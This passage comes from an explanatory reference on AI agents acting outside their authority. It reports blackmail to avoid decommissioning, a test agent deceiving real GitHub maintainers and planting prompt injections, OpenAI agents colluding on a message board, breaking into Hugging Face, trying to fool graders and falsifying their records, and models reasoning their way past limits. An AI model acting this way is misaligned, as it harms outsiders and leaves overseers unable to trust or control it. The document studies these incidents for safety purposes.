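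A few added lines cut blackmail by nearly two thirds, but the model still broke an explicit rule in more than one run in three, so such instructions are not a sufficient guardrail on their own. Wang and colleagues, whose rebuilt incidents contained no such conflict of goals, found that a warning naming the hazard could nearly eliminate the harm. This may be because their agents had mostly overlooked the hazard until the warning pointed it out. The blackmailing models had already written down what was wrong with the plan, so they learned little from a rule against it.

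An agent's goal is also an instruction, and operators often state it more forcefully than the limits. In the blackmail scenario the goal came first, and models cited it as their justification. One wrote that its "primary directive" was to serve American interests and that decommissioning would end its ability to do so. In Rathbun's file the encouragement to push back was specific, while the restraint was a general remark about manners. An operator who wants an agent to stop when it is refused should therefore write that a refusal ends the task, rather than just telling it to be polite, and should keep the file where the agent cannot edit it.

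### Training the reasons

Training has an advantage over instructions because the operator cannot forget to include it. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then use examples and rewards to train it to behave as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail to a gap in that second stage. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. This had been adequate for a chatbot, but it gave the model few relevant examples to draw on when it was put in charge of a mailbox.

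The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and tested it on three honeypots, which are test scenarios that offer a model a forbidden route to its goal. These involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before retraining, the model took the forbidden route 22% of the time on average across the three.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant had not misbehaved. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction telling the model to think carefully, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model learned from the answers without seeing it. In these transcripts, unlike the first set, the assistant also explained why it behaved well. Training on them lowered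 the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A much smaller set of ordinary conversations did equally well. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant has no decision to make itself. The set had about 3 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with 85 million for the honeypot set. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A model had rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and without that step the rate was 19%.

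In other experiments, the researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution, mixed with fictional stories of AIs behaving well. None of the stories was about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This fits the idea that the original model was reproducing a familiar plot, although Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories caused the drop.

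One of their tests is relevant to Rathbun. During training, the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers, which reduced misbehaviour more than training on the same answers without the instruction. A model trained to behave well under a ruthless instruction should be harder to lead astray with a soul document, though the experiment measured behaviour in honeypots, not during months of unsupervised work under a persona.

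### What a score of zero is worth

According to a summary of Anthropic's figures by the technical blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), the blackmail rate fell from 96% for Claude Opus 4 to 0% for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. A low rate is less reassuring for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained both directly on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was trained with broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the test risky because it can remove the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

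Models trained after the blackmail study was published may also have been trained on descriptions of the test. For their experiments, the researchers chose models whose initial training predated its publication. Recognising the test could matter a lot, since Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in only 6.5% of the runs it called a test.

Even when a test result of zero blackmail is genuine, the model may still blackmail on rare occasions. If a model blackmails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no blackmail in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a true rate of 1% would get through 100 runs with no blackmail about 37% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes the current tests and does not guarantee the same behaviour in other situations.

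Anthropic lists a mid-2026 study of other failures, in which newer models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Kutasov and colleagues also say they claim no effect on reward hacking where training encourages it. This matters for the incidents in this reference because many agents that left their scope were trying to finish a task, and nothing threatened their existence. Rewards for finishing tasks in one part of training can outweigh the better reasons taught in another.

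### When the task cannot be finished within the rules

Developers write down the conduct they are training for, and three of these documents address what an agent should do when it has run out of permitted options. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers obstacles in long autonomous work, such as a failed test or a denied permission. It cautions Claude against reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard does not apply or that the situation is not real. Claude may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting a safeguard.

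OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*. Its late-2025 edition limits an agent to a "scope of autonomy" agreed with the user. The scope defines which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Only the user's explicit approval can widen the scope, so an agent that needs to go beyond it should stop and ask.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above completing a task, so a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models may not expand their own goals and that any agent they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict as their own. Microsoft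 has not yet used the draft in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is meant to guide development from 2027.

All three companies want the agent to accept failure, but they differ in how they expect to ensure that it does. OpenAI's rule works well when a user is present to answer. It is harder to apply overnight, when the agent must either wait for hours or decide alone. Microsoft's ranking requires the least judgement, provided the agent can recognise a workaround when it finds one. Anthropic relies most on the model's own reasoning and names the mistakes the model is likely to make. This is useful against an agent that argues itself out of a rule, but it makes the outcome depend more on the agent's judgement.

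Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, sees another danger in Anthropic's approach. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he objects that the constitution treats Claude's consciousness and moral status as open questions. He argues that a model trained on such a text could come to act as if entitled to freedoms and rights, which would make it harder to control. If he is right, we would expect such a model to resist deletion. The blackmail experiments so far suggest the opposite. Training on material derived from the constitution reduced blackmail, and the retrained model quoted earlier wrote that an AI willing to blackmail its operators to avoid shutdown ought to be shut down. But the researchers did not test the passages on moral status separately, so Suleyman could still be right about their effect.

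These texts affect an agent only if training makes it follow them. Kutasov and colleagues list making rewards consistent with the constitution as one of the unsolved problems.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided that training had not done enough for GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back for directions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on how it reported its own actions.

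Overstepping and misreporting are worse together than either is alone, because a user can correct an agent that admits it overstepped but has no reason to check one that misreports what it did. The *Model Spec* already limited agents to an agreed scope, so the behaviour was not due to a missing rule. The newer model followed its developer's written standard less closely than its predecessor did, which shows that a new version does not automatically improve this kind of behaviour.

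Shelving the model kept it from the public, but it can still do damage inside OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but points to its repeated failures to contain models during internal use. He also argues that a private company with money at stake should not be the one to decide. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the faults, which is consistent with believing that further training can repair them.

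The comparison with the predecessor also sets a modest standard. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

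## A UK government test in which agents targeted real people

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. This was two months before UK AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, left open whether the agents knew that these people were real. Later experiments suggest that knowing would have made little difference to how the model behind most of the incident behaved.

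### What the agents did

AISI measures what attackers could do with AI models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The July exercise compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs by seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
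|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These cases were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts an earlier agent had left behind. The table is also weak evidence about the other five models. If they shared their 44 runs evenly, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would still behave well in all nine about 39% of the time.

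In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change containing the code, and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. It also sent harmful material directly to people and carried out a prompt injection by planting instructions for their AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

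The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. The people running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed change. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

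### Access is not permission

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most that the models could do. The agents ran in a sandbox that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out of it. However, nothing in the setup protected people outside AISI, such as a volunteer maintainer on GitHub.

The agents could therefore do far more than AISI wanted them to. They had internet access so that they could download tools. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the agent's working summary of its task, which names three connected networks as the target and puts a few parts of the test setup off limits, but mentions no limits on internet use. AISI admits that it never told the agents not to deceive people, and says it had not been clear that models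 with alignment training needed such an instruction.

Higgins's argument in the first section, that an action nobody restricted is not rogue, is weak here. Anyone at AISI could have stated the limit beforehand, and the institute left it out because it expected the models to observe it anyway. Even permission from AISI would not have been enough, since it has no authority to let an agent deceive a stranger or tamper with a stranger's software.

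The omission still matters for responsibility. Willison (2026) writes that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the blame on the people who ran the test. They chose the agent's access and filters and could have tightened both. The agent's conduct can still be called rogue even if they are to blame.

### The institute's explanations

AISI's report attributes the behaviour to several causes, which explain different parts of it. Persistence explains why the agent kept looking for new routes, and its instructions called for persistence ("Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work"). But a persistent agent could have spent three days on the simulated networks, so persistence alone doesn't explain why it turned to deceiving people.

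Misconfigured tasks explain more of the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the intended scope, as with the impossible task in the first section's table. AISI rejects this as a full explanation because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. But those tasks were still hard, and an agent that keeps failing at a solvable task may have trouble telling it from an impossible one.

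Blocking open internet access would have prevented all 19 actions, whatever the models were inclined to do. The activity lasted so long because the test had no live monitoring, but that does not explain why it began. AISI's general security monitoring caught unusual traffic after the fact, but a monitor watching the test itself could have flagged or blocked the first action against an outsider.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI has tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it can resume most of the paused tests. These measures make it less important whether a model respects an unstated limit.

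### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

The agent may have targeted real people by mistake. It was taking part in an exercise with invented networks, and its notes called the maintainers "personas". If it had good grounds for thinking they were fictional, the attack was closer to an error than to rogue behaviour. That excuse is much weaker if the agent saw evidence that they were real and explained it away.

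The agent's efforts to hide what it was doing don't prove that it knew it was breaking a limit, because an agent that believed it was playing against fictional people would also conceal harmful code from them as part of the game. Concealment from AISI would be stronger evidence.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated the question by returning to a point partway through the attack. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its own earlier work, because long runs go through compaction, the process that may have removed Summer Yue's instruction in the Meta case. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise and that the attack would have real consequences. They then let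 the model continue the task from each version, while another model simulated the results of its actions, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications, on average, to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

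This experiment is the best evidence on whether a mistaken belief excuses the agent. In the original incident, Mythos 5 may well have said the maintainer was fictional if asked. But correcting that belief in the experiment did not stop the attack, so the belief probably wasn't what had allowed it. However, the edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, so the result shows that the model would continue an attack already under way, but is weaker evidence of whether it would start one knowing the maintainer was real.

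The model also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for AI coding assistants, although many human developers keep such a file. In 17%, it argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider. This assumes that the attack was authorised, which was the point in question.

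As the attack went on, the agent described the maintainer as simulated more often. But the evidence it had seen mostly pointed the other way. The researchers had another model assess that evidence in 25 of these runs, and it found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and evidence for a link in only one. They call this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the agent's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish the task.

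A more modest explanation for the gap between answers and actions is that a direct question prompts the model to reason about harm, which it may not do while working. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The agent would then resemble a careless worker more than a dishonest one. The two explanations can both be true, and neither makes the attacks acceptable.

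The attack on the maintainer was rogue behaviour under the first section's definition, whatever the agent believed. The agent's beliefs help to show what kind of failure it was and what might prevent another. An agent that mistakes a real person for a fictional one needs better information, but Mythos 5 continued even after receiving better information in the experiment.

An explicit order worked much better than the facts alone. When the researchers added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). The section also repeated that the maintainers were real and out of scope, so the order may not account for the whole effect. Still, the instruction that AISI had thought unnecessary would probably have prevented many of the attacks. It would not have been a sufficient guardrail, since the model sometimes attacked despite it.

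### What Anthropic's models believed

Days before AISI's report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real systems in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, in test setups built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

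| Model | What it wrote about its target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and in two reasoned that it must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | Treated its targets as simulated, then concluded that one had no connection to the exercise | Stopped |

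The models' actions affected real systems. Opus 4.7 accessed a company database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, and Mythos 5 used credentials it obtained this way to enter a security company's systems. The internal model compromised one company's application before it stopped.

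The models' error is more understandable because they had been falsely told that they had no internet access. An agent that believes this can infer that any website it reaches must be a simulation. That reasonably excuses the early steps of each run, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing after it had recognised a real company. The case of Mythos 5 is less clear. It recognised the danger but dismissed it for poor reasons, including that the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which was the correct year.

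In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. AISI's case makes that view hard to maintain, because the same model was deliberately given internet access there and still treated real people as characters. By 31 August, the company had changed its emphasis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment failures alongside the security failures: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. It also advises testers to check that a task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment. If the environment is misconfigured, an instruction still applies, but a claim is false and may mislead the agent.

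The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search uncovered a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January. Nobody discovered it until August. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, all four incidents happened in pre-release tests built by the same outside partner.

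Both organisations suspect training contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest it may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data. Anthropic tested a related idea by training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public Claude models did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused these incidents.

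### Would other models do the same?

To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges. Each began with a record of many failed attempts on a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often the agent then tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. They also examined what models wrote in runs where the model did not complete an attack.

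| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
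| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well attack, so GPT-5.5's score partly reflects its limited ability. A test of whether agents respect the limits of their authority has to include forbidden actions that they are capable of carrying out.

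The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute it to training. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not predict what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated.

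Suspecting a test can therefore push behaviour in either direction. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in the runs it called a test. In the security challenges, a model that suspects someone is judging its conduct may also hold back, but one that only thinks its targets are fake has a reason to attack them. Models sometimes mistake real surroundings for simulated ones outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often its models claimed to be in a simulation during the company's internal use. For that reason, they advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings simulated.

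Most of the evidence on these incidents so far comes from AISI, which ran the July test, and the companies that built the models. AISI planned from the start to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review its incident. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is giving METR the transcripts and relevant access for this review. The review has not yet appeared. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for a separate review of the incidents in its own tests.

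## How an OpenAI test became an intrusion at Hugging Face

METR reviewed the summer's largest incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as a technical report by OpenAI. The problems began in training runs in May, and several groups of OpenAI staff saw some of them before the intrusion.

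### From a missing file to an outage

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes and usually wants each agent to work alone. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software packages from a shared internal server. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server.

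Four days later, another agent couldn't get a protein database file it needed. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes, added their own and started exchanging information.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly with the help of these notes. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

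The agents' heavy use of the server brought it down late on 4 July. This time, responders found evidence that someone had broken in with administrator rights. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, which cleared the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### The intrusion and its discovery

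Agents regained internet access on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its misuse filters switched off for the test. On 10 July, an agent obtained credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the others.

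Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for cloud accounts, databases and the company's messaging system. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the only customer-facing data the agents compromised was in five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four accounts on other services.

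Most of the attack ended early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including those coordinating it, stopped at once. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

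OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time about agents attacking the company's own research systems. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

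On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the company was unaware of the breach for a week. It found out only because other agents had set off an alarm inside OpenAI.

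### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym consists of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag, as in the UK test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this set. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

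(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This matches the first section's table, where out-of-bounds plans account for every success once permitted plans stop working. A task that no model has solved might still be solvable, but METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That is more than OpenAI's 22%, possibly because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, even one obtained by a forbidden route.

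To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board. OpenAI set the budgets, so the pattern isn't just a result of agents reasoning longer on hard tasks.

### How training can reward out-of-bounds means

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), which introduces an agent model called ROME, describes the usual loop. The model attempts a task through a series of actions, a grader gives the whole attempt a single score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, the score does not reflect whether the agent stayed within its scope.

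In one example from OpenAI's investigation, an agent in training had to publish a post on a practice social media site. The instructions required the post's updated time to read noon on 22 April 2025, but the site gave the agent no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that it could take control of the machine, and changed the time from there. It received a positive reward because the post showed the required time.

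Such a reward matters even when few agents earn it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 agents attempt this task. Five go out of bounds and score 1, while the other 995 use only the site's own controls and score 0. A common training method compares each score with the average, which here is 0.005. Each out-of-bounds attempt scores 0.995 above average, and each of the others scores 0.005 below it. By this measure, training reinforces each violation 199 times as strongly as it discourages each failure. Any agent that honestly reports that it couldn't set the time also scores 0, so training slightly discourages honesty too.

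The model may also learn something much broader than how to change a clock, such as looking for a way around its tools whenever they are inadequate. OpenAI found a similar case in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent briefly considered whether it was allowed to access and copy the original, then wrote "We just need solve. Fine." It did both and received a high reward.

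A developer can reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken, and OpenAI says it is expanding graders that do this. But such a grader must distinguish broken tasks from difficult ones, or agents will learn to give up on the difficult ones. OpenAI says that broken tasks are hard to eliminate at the scale of its training. It adds that developers sometimes want agents to find unexpected shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

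When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during a run that contributed to the research model. This alone does not prove that rewards caused the increase, since a more capable model may also find more openings. Anthropic's experiment with training tasks that allowed cheating, described in the previous section, provides some of the missing evidence.

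### Alibaba's ROME

ROME, built by a team at Alibaba, reportedly mined cryptocurrency (used computing power to earn digital coins) during training. This would be a different kind of failure from the one at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents were trying to improve their scores, but earning coins doesn't help an agent pass a programming test.

The training method in *Let It Flow* suggests one way such a side activity could persist. The grader scores the whole attempt, so if an agent mines coins and also completes its task, training may reinforce the mining along with the useful work. ROME's developers used a method that assigns credit to separate stretches of an attempt, which might reduce this effect. But a test of whether the code works would still not penalize the mining.

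The developers ran each ROME agent in its own sandbox, with its own limits on network access, to contain any agent that misbehaved. Such a sandbox protects other machines but does not control how an agent uses the computing power it already has. The network limits should still have made mining harder, because mining normally requires an outside connection.

ROME's scores were modest by the standards of July 2026. It solved 57.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and 24.7% in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. If the report of mining is right, an agent can misuse its resources without being among the most capable. Breaking into a defended company, as OpenAI's agents did, takes considerably more skill.

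### Was it a rare confluence of events?

OpenAI describes the intrusion as an "outlier scenario" produced by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Some evidence supports this reading. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and METR found only about 1,200 on the main message board, or at most 6% if there were at least 20,000 in all. In late July, OpenAI also said it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale.

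But these conditions were connected. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to keep searching, and a long search makes it more likely to find other agents' messages. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent. The incidents of 8 and 12 May had already combined missing files with persistent agents and a shared server. During part of the research model's training, agents could use the message board and had unintended internet access.

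OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI attributes this communication to training in which agents could legitimately work together, and says rewards then reinforced it. All of this began before ExploitGym was restarted in July.

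METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. Some of the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, so OpenAI cannot attribute the problem entirely to an experimental model it never planned to release.

The evidence from training comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover training. OpenAI's graphs show only part of a training run, and its monitors were searching with hindsight. Still, the company had little reason to exaggerate a trend that counts against its account. The unusual combination helps explain why so many agents reached Hugging Face at once, but the agents' tendency to leave their scope was already growing.

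### The check that did not exist

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. As the first section noted, Dubach treated this view as an interpretation, and METR's findings support that caution. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it.

The agents didn't think this would be enough. They concluded from ExploitGym's published paper that an automated grader would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They put most of their effort into fooling this grader. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the grader worked. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records.

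OpenAI never added that check to its version of the test. The grader evaluated only the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and passed. OpenAI acknowledges that none of their later work improved their scores, but it names the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident.

METR's figures are consistent with both motives. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that about 60% were mainly interested in the grader, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These proportions are rough, because METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The finding that the agents already had the flags is much better supported, because OpenAI reports it too.

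The agents wrongly expected a strict check, which led them to cheat more elaborately instead of stopping. If they had known how simple the grader was, they might not have broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have recorded passing scores for tasks they hadn't solved. It is still a good idea for test designers to check how an agent obtained its answer, provided the agent can't tamper with the check and has an acceptable way to report failure.

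The agents' instructions also contradict Higgins's objection that OpenAI had not restricted what the agents did. OpenAI did not publish the prompt, as Forlini notes, but METR had access to the transcripts and reports that OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another recognised that the attack was outside its scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents refused to take part. The attack was therefore rogue behaviour, even though its purpose was only to pass a test.

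### What OpenAI's staff knew

Three groups at OpenAI saw warning signs before the intrusion. Each knew something that would have helped the others.

| Group | Messages between agents | Forbidden internet access | Administrator-level break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Saw an agent using the board | Saw several instances | Had not happened yet |
| On-call responders, 27 June | Knew about the board | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI does not say |
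| Leaders of the response, 5 July | Did not know about the board or its significance | Did not understand the wider implications | Knew |

On 27 June, eight days before the second group began its work, responders connected the message board to ExploitGym. The leaders of the July response did not know about it, which is the hardest lapse to excuse. Investigators could still have looked for the messages, because OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage when it took the machine offline.

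OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so staff who traced an attack to the test may have concluded that the agents were doing their job. But agents were also exchanging messages and moving through OpenAI's network, and neither was part of the task.

The July team appears to have treated the outage mainly as a security problem. This was partly reasonable, because the server had a serious flaw, which the team repaired promptly. But agents had found that flaw while trying to get around the limits of a test, and the repair did not change that behaviour. On 7 July, OpenAI gave persistent agents another set of tasks, many of them unsolved, and the agents found a different flaw the next day.

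OpenAI says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may require several specialist teams. The company is writing rules on when staff must escalate a warning, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart, which suggests that it lacked such rules in the summer. The people running ExploitGym also had little help from automated oversight, because the monitors that read agents' chains of thought were not running on these tests.

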